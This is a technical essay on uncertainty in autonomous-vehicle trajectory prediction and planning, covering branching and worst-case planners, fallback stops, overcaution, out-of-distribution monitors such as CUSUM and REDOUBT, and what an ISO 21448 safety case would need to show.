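CogDrive predicts well, with a miss rate of 12.0% on Argoverse 2, against 12.6% for the best earlier models it was compared with. There is much less evidence for its planner. Huang and colleagues describe one closed-loop case, at an intersection, and give no collision rates or comparison with a planner that doesn't branch. In this case, the ego vehicle approaches at 3.2 m/s and another car at 2.8 m/s. The ego vehicle slows at 0.9 m/s² while the other car's intention is unclear, then accelerates at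 0.7 m/s² once the other car seems likely to yield. The case was not very demanding, because the ego vehicle could have stopped from 3.2 m/s in about 3 m.

Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CoPlanner*, object that most branching planners treat the forecast as fixed, as if other drivers would do the same thing whatever the ego vehicle did. Their planner samples the movements of the ego vehicle and the other road users together:

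1. It generates several short first segments for everyone in the scene and discards those that fail checks on safety, traffic rules, comfort and progress.
2. If none passes, the car brakes hard.
3. For each remaining segment, it generates a number of longer futures that all begin in the same way.
4. It scores each ego plan by its average cost over those futures and picks the best.

Zhong and colleagues report better closed-loop results than earlier planners on nuPlan, both with traffic that reacts and with traffic that follows the recording. However, averaging over branches is less cautious than requiring every branch to be safe, and the result depends on which futures the planner samples. If a turn has a 5% probability and the planner draws ten futures, there is a 60% chance that none of them includes the turn.

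Branches can also cover road users the car cannot see. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) calculates where a hidden vehicle or pedestrian could emerge and keeps a safe response ready. It also plans for the possibility that the next view will show an empty road. According to the paper, this removed the sudden interruptions that otherwise occur when a separate safety system overrides the planner.

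### Worst-case planning

A worst-case planner chooses the plan whose most harmful outcome is least bad, ignoring how likely each outcome is. Zheng and colleagues distinguish two versions. The older one looks for a single sequence of controls that works in every case, but such a sequence is often too cautious or doesn't exist. The newer one plans over a tree of outcomes because the car will observe more and adapt. These trees grow fast with the number of road users.

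A single unrealistic prediction can make a worst-case planner too cautious. If training for diversity produces a predicted path in which the oncoming car swerves at random into the ego lane, the ego vehicle will brake at every encounter. An engineer can make the planner less cautious by using the conditional value at risk, which is the average penalty over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose a collision has a probability of 0.05 and a penalty of 100, and all other outcomes have no penalty. The ordinary average is 5, the worst case is 100, and the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 50.

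A planner can also take the worst case over models instead of over predicted futures. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) introduced robust imitative planning, in which each model in an ensemble scores every candidate ego plan by how likely a human expert would be to drive it. The planner picks the plan whose lowest score across the models is highest.

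Suppose three models give one plan relative likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and give another plan 0.3 each. The first plan has the higher plain average, but the worst-case rule selects the second because it compares only each plan's lowest likelihood. Averaging the logarithms also selects the second, since the logarithm of 0.001 is so low. Filos and colleagues tested both cautious rules, along with an optimistic rule that uses each plan's highest likelihood. They trained the models in one CARLA town and measured how often the car completed manoeuvres absent from the training data.

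| Rule | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic model | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the logarithms | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Most pessimistic model | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The optimistic rule also uses an ensemble, so the difference at roundabouts comes from caution rather than from having more models. Full pessimism did little better than averaging the logarithms overall, and it did worse on hills. Even the best rule failed at more than half of the roundabouts.

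Filos and colleagues also measured how much the models' scores for a plan varied. In 50 scenes that led to a crash, this variance was a useful warning four seconds before the crash, while a single model's likelihood was not. Distelzweig and colleagues found that the same measure hardly correlated with prediction error on ordinary nuScenes traffic. The measure seems better suited to unfamiliar roads than to judging whether another driver will turn in everyday traffic.

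### Stopping or handing over

If no plan passes the checks, the car has to give up its route and should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. Stopping in the middle of a junction rarely qualifies, so any rule that stops the car wherever the spread rises may fail to reach this condition.

A fallback works only if it begins early enough. At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 35.6 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so an alarm at 30 m comes too late, however accurate it is. Handover needs even more room, because the car travels 75 m if the driver takes 5 s to resume control. It also requires a driver on standby.

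Filos and colleagues used validation data to set their threshold for calling on a human expert, so that the system missed no more than a chosen share of failures. The share of false alarms then depends on the quality of the signal. The threshold for stopping should be much stricter than the one for slowing down, because a few needless stops on a motorway could kill someone, while a few needless reductions in speed do little harm. Ambiguity about an oncoming driver usually clears up within seconds, so it seldom justifies giving up the route, and an unfamiliar input is a better reason to do so.

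### The cost of too much caution

Braking to a stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s to a stop, and a driver 15 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard. That driver covers 22.5 m before braking and hits the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle only slows to 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 7.5 m and the vehicles don't collide. A planner that brakes hard should therefore include the traffic behind when it calculates risk.

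The other drawback is that the car may never move. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) analyses what he calls the freezing robot problem. When a planner forecasts each person in a crowd separately, the uncertain regions grow with time until they cover every way forward. The robot then stops or takes an arbitrary detour, and the detour can be more dangerous than waiting. In one of his illustrations, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

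Trautman argues that a better predictor with a narrower spread is not enough to prevent freezing, because a robot can freeze even with exact predictions of everybody's path. People walking towards it shoulder to shoulder leave no gap. They would open one if the robot approached, but a forecast that leaves out their response to the robot can't include that gap. Drivers in dense traffic likewise open gaps for a car that has started to merge.

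Trautman addresses this by predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly, with a model in which they make room for one another. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 runs through a university cafeteria. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. The cooperative version did about as well as a human operator at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre.

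Other papers reach the same conclusion. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) treats coupling prediction with planning as necessary to avoid freezing, and *SICNav* (2023) attributes freezing to planners that cannot find a path they are certain enough is free of collisions. Branching plans also help because the car no longer needs one path that is safe in every future.

Relying on other people's cooperation is riskier for a car than for a cafeteria robot. The robot moves slowly, and a pedestrian who fails to make room can usually step aside at the last moment. At 15 m/s, a driver who has not seen the ego vehicle won't make room, and the mistake may be fatal. It seems reasonable for the car to count on cooperation when estimating progress, while keeping a branch in its plan that lets it stop if the other driver doesn't cooperate.

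### How slowing changes the next forecast

Other drivers react to what the ego vehicle does. Suppose that 10% of oncoming drivers turn across its path if it holds its speed, but 60% do so if it slows, because they take the slowing as an invitation. If 70% of the cars in the training data held their speed and the rest slowed, a predictor that ignores the ego vehicle's plan will give the turn a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. This is correct on average, but too high if the ego vehicle holds its speed and too low if it slows.

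If the car slows because the forecast is ambiguous, the true probability of a turn rises to 0.6, and the entropy of conflict versus no conflict rises from 0.56 to 0.67 nats. If the car held its speed instead, the entropy would be 0.33 nats. If the rule is to brake more whenever the forecast is uncertain, the car will keep slowing until it stops and the other driver turns. If the other driver is equally cautious, both cars may stop and wait, with the forecast as ambiguous as before.

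The planner can avoid this loop by using a separate forecast for each ego plan. CoPlanner takes a step toward this by sampling everyone's movements together, and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* lists forecasts that depend on the ego plan as future work. Such forecasts are hard to learn from recordings because human drivers often slow when they see that another car is about to turn. A model may learn that slowing and turning occur together without learning which causes which. It would then overestimate how often the ego vehicle's slowing causes other drivers to turn.

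Replayed traffic like that in the CogDrive example doesn't react to the ego vehicle, so it can't show whether approach speed affects the other car's decision to turn. An engineer could test this by randomly varying the approach speed, in a simulator with reactive drivers or within safe limits on a test track, and counting how often the other car turns at each speed.

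## Detecting confident errors, when the candidates agree and are wrong

Calling a slower model and driving more cautiously both depend on a wide spread as a warning, but the candidates can also agree and be wrong, which is a confident error. For example, just before an oncoming car turns, all six predicted trajectories might continue straight, leaving the spread too narrow to open the gate. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because many correct forecasts on open roads have an equally narrow spread.

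### Where confident errors come from

Some confident errors begin in perception. In its standard on such hazards, ISO (2022) warns that the scene a vehicle perceives is incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and possibly wrong. If the sensors miss a motorcyclist behind the oncoming car, the predictor outputs no candidate trajectories for the motorcyclist, and the spread doesn't account for that rider. An ensemble doesn't help if all its members receive the same list of detected objects.

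Other confident errors involve behaviour missing from the training data. If the recordings came from a city that bans left turns at such junctions, the predictor may give a left turn almost no probability.

A bias in the data can also mislead every member of an ensemble in the same way. Turning cars often disappear behind other vehicles, which leaves gaps in their recorded tracks. If engineers discard tracks with gaps before training, every member will underestimate how often drivers turn. The variance that Filos and colleagues use as a warning then stays low. If three members assign log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1 to a plan to drive on, the variance is only 0.007, whether or not the other driver is about to turn.

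Some of these errors are bad luck. If a model correctly gives a turn a probability of 2%, two drivers in a hundred will still turn, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes make them.

### How many errors remain

Suppose a fast planner makes 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 scenes. A gate flags 10,000 scenes and catches 800 of the errors.

| Scenes | Number | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
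| Flagged | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 200 | 0.22% |

The gate ranks scenes well, since the error rate is 36 times as high in flagged scenes as in the others. But even if a slow system fixed every error in the flagged scenes, 200 errors would remain, all in scenes the gate did not flag. If it fixed only half, 600 would remain.

The slow system can also spoil sound plans. If E is the number of errors, c the share that the gate catches, f the share of those that the slow system fixes, F the number of flagged scenes and h the share of sound plans that it spoils, the number of errors left is

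R = E(1 − cf) + h(F − cE)

With f = 0.5 and h = 1%, the slow system adds 92 errors, bringing the total to 692. At h = 4.3%, the added errors cancel the entire benefit.

In this example, raising f from 0.5 to 0.75 removes 200 more errors, while raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 removes only 50. It therefore makes sense to improve the slow system first, although that alone can never bring the total below 200. If spread carries no information about the remaining errors, even flagging another 10,000 scenes would catch only about 22 of them.

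These errors are also hard to find in testing. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged scenes would contain about two of them on average, and there is an 11% chance that it would contain none. Estimating the error rate to within about 20% (one standard error) takes roughly 11,000 unflagged scenes.

### Comparing forecasts with what happens next

A car can detect a confident error by comparing its forecast with what the other driver does. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents an early detector of this kind that ignores harmless mistakes. For example, if the predictor forecasts that an oncoming car will go straight, the detector should raise an alarm when that car turns across the ego vehicle's path, but not when it turns away.

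1. The predictor samples M futures for each road user, and the planner computes the cost of each one at every future time step. A higher cost means a worse outcome for the ego vehicle.
2. When each time step arrives, the car computes the cost of the actual situation.
3. The detector raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as all but n of the predicted costs.

A narrow spread makes this detector more sensitive. If the other car goes straight in every sampled future, all the predicted costs are low, and the actual cost exceeds them soon after the car starts to turn. However, the test compares only ranks, so when the candidates nearly coincide, a tiny, harmless rise in cost can also trigger it.

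The detector comes with bounds on its error rates. Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an actual cost in the top share p of the predicted distribution. The probability of a false alarm is then at most

Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i)

With p = 5%, n = 0 and M = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. The bound on missed anomalies is 1 minus the same sum, or 95.1%, so an engineer can guarantee a low rate of one kind of error but not both.

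In practice, the detector did better than those bounds. Farid and colleagues tested it on 2,568 forecasts from nuPlan scenarios and labelled the harmful errors by hand. The table gives each method's results at its best threshold.

| Method | AUROC | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues' detector | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision at constant speed and heading | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
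| Collision possible if the other driver tried to cause one | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Actual position unlikely under the forecast | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The last method, which uses the forecast's own probabilities, did far worse than a time-to-collision check that needs no learned predictor. Many drivers do unlikely things that don't affect the ego vehicle.

Only 3.5% of the forecasts contained a harmful error, so even at the best threshold the detector gave about 208 false alarms for 83 correct ones. When Farid and colleagues instead used the bound to try to keep missed failures below 5%, the detector missed 13.9%, partly because the human labels also covered costs outside the top 5%.

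The check takes less than 0.1 ms because it reuses costs that the planner has already computed. However, it can raise an alarm only once the turn has begun. It also uses the perceived scene, so an undetected motorcyclist does not raise the cost.

### Watching errors accumulate

One surprising driver may mean little, but a run of poor forecasts suggests that the car has entered conditions its predictor cannot handle. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) looks for such runs with CUSUM, a statistical test that adds up evidence over time. If f is the usual distribution of errors, g the distribution after a change and eₜ the latest error, the score is

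Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(eₜ)/f(eₜ)])

Suppose errors are usually about 1 m and rise to about 2 m after the change, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in both cases. A 1 m error lowers the score by 2, though never below zero, and a 2 m error raises it by 2. With an alarm threshold of 6, three 2 m errors in a row raise the alarm, but a single 2 m error is cancelled if a 1 m error follows.

A single error distribution does not fit both quiet motorways and busy streets. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that prediction errors alternate between a low-error and a high-error regime, which they call modes. The high-error regime made up 5.9% to 42.3% of the errors, depending on the dataset and predictor. Their detector assigns each new error to the more probable regime, then uses that regime's error distribution,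 score and alarm threshold.

When a real change makes the errors larger, the detector may assign them to the high-error regime and score them as less unusual. In the published formula, the alarm threshold falls as a regime's errors become more variable, so only the error distribution can make the detector more tolerant of noisy traffic.

Guo and Su compared the two detectors in simulations with different patterns of switching between regimes. Delay is the worst-case average number of time steps between the change and the alarm.

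| Switching pattern | Single regime: delay | Steps between false alarms | Two regimes: delay | Steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 2,800 | 11.8 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the current regime | 18.7 | 1,200 | 11.2 | 2,200 |
| Independent at each step | 13.8 | 1,800 | 12.9 | 2,600 |
| Arbitrary | 17.2 | 1,300 | 12.0 | 2,500 |

The two-regime detector was better on both measures in every case. Still, for a car that makes ten forecasts a second, an alarm every 2,200 steps means more than one every four minutes, which is too often if the alarm stops the car.

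Those results also assume the detector knows what errors will look like after the change. In a separate test, the delay was 8.2 steps with this knowledge and 12.4 without it. The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in both cases, which by Guo and Su's definition means about one false alarm every 29 steps. An engineer therefore needs the false-alarm rate to interpret any published delay.

Step counts also exclude the time spent waiting for the outcome, which is five seconds for a five-second forecast. Scoring only the first second of the forecast gives an earlier warning but can miss errors that develop slowly.

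Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, address what they call silent failures, in which forecasts look plausible and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise while accuracy collapses. Their new detector, DC-MMD, examines pairs of consecutive errors, so it can notice a change in how errors follow one another even when their average size is the same. It measures the distance Dₖ between the pairs in block k and those from familiar driving, subtracts an allowance ζ for ordinary variation, and accumulates the rest:

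Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − ζ)

The detector raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. Under the proof's assumptions, the bound on the detection delay grows in proportion to b, while the guaranteed average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with b. Accepting a somewhat longer delay can therefore prevent many false alarms. The proof requires the change to exceed ζ.

| Traffic | Likelihood of single errors | Two-regime CUSUM | DC-MMD |
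|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Mixed urban | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Dense urban | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

These are AUROC scores for telling shifted driving from familiar driving. All three methods did worst in dense urban traffic, where errors switch regime most often. DC-MMD also cut the delay by 15% to 35% at similar false-alarm rates.

Guo and Su report a worst-case average delay of 17.5 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm because it checks for an alarm only at the end of each 50-step block. They mention a sliding window elsewhere, which may explain the figure.

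Both papers created their test changes by altering recorded trajectories. In the later paper, alterations averaging 0.5 m raised the average displacement error from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. Real snow or a new city might change the errors more gradually, which would be harder to detect.

### REDOUBT: checking the input as well as the plan

Checking whether the input is familiar can give a warning before any forecast has failed. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines such a check with an estimate of whether the ego plan is risky, and accepts only one of the four possible combinations as safe.

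| Input | Plan | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Certain | Safe | Driving straight across an intersection |
| Familiar | Uncertain | Unsafe | A left turn in dense traffic that ends in a collision |
| Unfamiliar | Certain | Unsafe | An overconfident turn across traffic |
| Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Unsafe | Leaving the drivable area at a drop-off point |

A gate based on spread would miss the overconfident turn, but a novelty check might detect it. Neither would detect a confident error on familiar input, which REDOUBT classes as safe.

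The novelty check uses flow matching, a method for learning a distribution by gradually transforming a simple one into it:

1. The planner's encoder turns each familiar training scene into a list of numbers, z₁.
2. A network learns a velocity field u that moves points from a mixture of Gaussians to the places where these encodings lie.
3. For a new scene, the method runs the movement backwards from z₁ to its starting point z₀.
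4. It computes the log-likelihood of the scene, where a low value means the input is unfamiliar:

 log p₁(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·uₜ(zₜ) dt

The integral corrects for how much the flow spreads points out or squeezes them together.

A second network estimates the risk of the plan. To create its training labels, Wang, Zhou and colleagues cover the ego vehicle's outline with circles of radius R and measure the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge. When d is less than R, the collision penalty is exp(R − d) − 1 and the penalty for leaving the road is R − d. They average each penalty over the trajectory and label the plan a violation if the result exceeds a threshold. The network learns to predict these labels and the plan's distance from the human path. REDOUBT therefore treats a plan as uncertain when its predicted risk is high, rather than when the predicted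 trajectories spread widely.

REDOUBT was tested with four planners on nuPlan. The planners trained only on the more common half of the scenario types, which make up 95% of the data and counted as familiar. The table shows how well unfamiliar scenes were detected, averaged over the planners. The last column is the share of unfamiliar scenes that REDOUBT missed when it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones.

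| Test | Entropy of planner output, AUROC | Best earlier method, AUROC | REDOUBT, AUROC | Unfamiliar scenes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 55% |
| Closed loop, non-reactive traffic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 60% |
| Closed loop, reactive traffic | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 61% |

Entropy, the method closest to a spread measure, was only slightly better than chance, which is direct evidence that a planner's output can look certain on unfamiliar input. REDOUBT did much better but still missed more than half of the unfamiliar scenes at this false-alarm rate.

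REDOUBT's average AUROC for predicting at-fault collisions was 0.73 with non-reactive traffic and 0.76 with reactive traffic, compared with 0.60 and 0.66 for a score based on the planner's confidence. Its AUROC for predicting when the car would leave the road was 0.78 and 0.79, respectively. To catch 95% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic, it would have to flag 58% of the scenes without one. In the open-loop test, it closed 35% to 73% of the gap between the best earlier ranking of errors and a perfect ranking. It adds 3 to 11 ms per plan.

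The complete system has a reported recall of 90.5% for unsafe scenes, compared with 65.7% for the better of two single checks. Of the 90.5 percentage points, 78.6 come from unfamiliar scenes with a driving violation, 10.7 from unfamiliar scenes without one, and 1.2 from familiar scenes with one. The unfamiliar scenes without a violation correspond to "unfamiliar and certain", but the car did nothing wrong in them, so the 10.7 points don't show how many confident errors the system caught.

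Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't report how many false alarms accompany the 90.5%. If familiarity scores were normally distributed with equal variance in familiar and unfamiliar scenes, then at an AUROC of 0.82, catching 90% of the unfamiliar scenes would also flag about half of the familiar ones. Under the same assumption, 64% of unfamiliar scenes would be missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, close to the measured 61%.

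REDOUBT also mixes the planner's confidence into its familiarity score, with a weight of 20% to 50% at the best settings. This improved the average AUROC in all three tests, but it also makes a scene look more familiar when the planner is confident, which could hide the errors that a novelty check is meant to catch. The published risk formula adds confidence to predicted risk, so a confident plan would look riskier unless the normalisation reverses the sign. An engineer could keep novelty, risk and confidence as separate scores and check how many confident errors each one detects.

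Rarity is also an imperfect proxy for difficulty, because a rare type of scenario may be easy to drive and a common type can still include an unusual driver.

### What to monitor

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss | When it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts against what happened | Conditions in which the predictor keeps failing | The first error, and any undetected road user | After the outcome |
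| Disagreement with a simple predictor | A movement that the learned model ignores | An intention that the driver has not yet acted on | As the movement begins |
| Input novelty | Unfamiliar roads and traffic | Familiar scenes with unusual behaviour | Before the error |
| Gate rate by place and weather | A gate that has stopped responding | Individual errors | After many scenes |

As with calibration, the engineer should group past forecasts by spread. If the 90% regions contained the real position in only 70% of the last hour's narrow forecasts, the car should stop treating a narrow spread as a sign of a reliable forecast.

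A simple predictor might extrapolate each car's path from its present speed and turning rate. Suppose the oncoming car is travelling at 8 m/s and has started turning at 10° per second. The simple predictor puts it 2.8 m to the side after two seconds. If all the learned candidates stay within a metre of the straight path, their disagreement with the simple predictor is a warning, even though their spread is small. On a bend, the simple predictor should follow the lane, or it will give constant false alarms.

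The simple predictor needs its own inputs to detect failures of perception. If it uses the same object list as the learned model, both will miss a motorcyclist missing from that list. A separate radar-based check for anything approaching the ego path could still detect the motorcyclist.

The gate rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Suppose the gate normally opens in 10% of scenes, but in only 60 of the first 1,000 independent scenes in snow. That is more than four standard deviations below the expected 100. Either driving in snow is more predictable, or the predictor has become overconfident. The engineer can find out which by comparing the prediction errors in snow with those in dry weather.

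Each added monitor also raises false alarms. In the example with 100,000 scenes, a monitor that caught half of the 200 remaining errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound unflagged plans would raise about 4,500 false alarms and 100 correct ones. An alarm that is so rarely correct might justify slowing down slightly, but not stopping.

### What a safety argument would have to show

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed, such as a turn that the predictor never learned. The current edition, from 2022, has separate clauses on the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and on monitoring after the cars are in use. ISO began drafting its successor in July 2026. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the aim as showing that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe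 ones.

ISO distinguishes an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, from a validation target, the test result used to argue that the system meets the criterion. The share of errors that a gate catches is neither, since a gate that catches 80% of errors could be adequate for a planner that rarely makes them but not for one that often does.

ISO also defines a multiple-point functional insufficiency, a weakness that causes hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses in other parts of the system. A predictor that misses the turn and a gate that fails to flag the error fit this description. The engineer cannot multiply their separate failure rates to find how often both fail, because the same unusual junction may cause both failures. Similarly, a second monitor that misses half of all errors would reduce the 200 remaining errors to 100 only if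 its misses were independent of the gate's. If it missed every error that the gate misses, all 200 would remain.

University of York guidance on autonomous systems calls for a compelling safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. For a spread gate, it would need to include at least the following:

1. **Errors in unflagged scenes.** The engineer needs a random sample of scenes that the gate left alone, checked against what actually happened and against sensors that the predictor does not use. If the criterion allows one serious error in 100,000 such scenes, about 300,000 independent scenes without an error would give 95% confidence.
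2. **The effect of the slow system.** Closed-loop tests should count the errors it fixes and the ones it introduces, with its real delay.
3. **Shared failures.** Tests should remove road users from the perceived scene, leave whole manoeuvres out of the training data and check which monitors fail together.
4. **Unknown scenarios.** The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next scene contains a new kind of failure as the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of scenes. If 30 kinds each appeared once in 100,000 randomly sampled scenes, the chance is about 0.03%. The estimate doesn't apply to a city or season outside the sample.
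5. **Operation.** The company needs limits on prediction errors and gate rates for each place and type of weather, and a rule for restricting the service when the car exceeds them.

The safety case is simpler if it does not depend on the gate. The engineer would show that the fast planner and an independent emergency-braking system meet the acceptance criterion with the gate permanently closed. A missed warning would then only leave the plan unimproved. This argument holds only if the car never drives faster or leaves smaller margins because the spread is narrow. Otherwise, the gate's confident errors could add to the risk, and the safety case would have to cover them.
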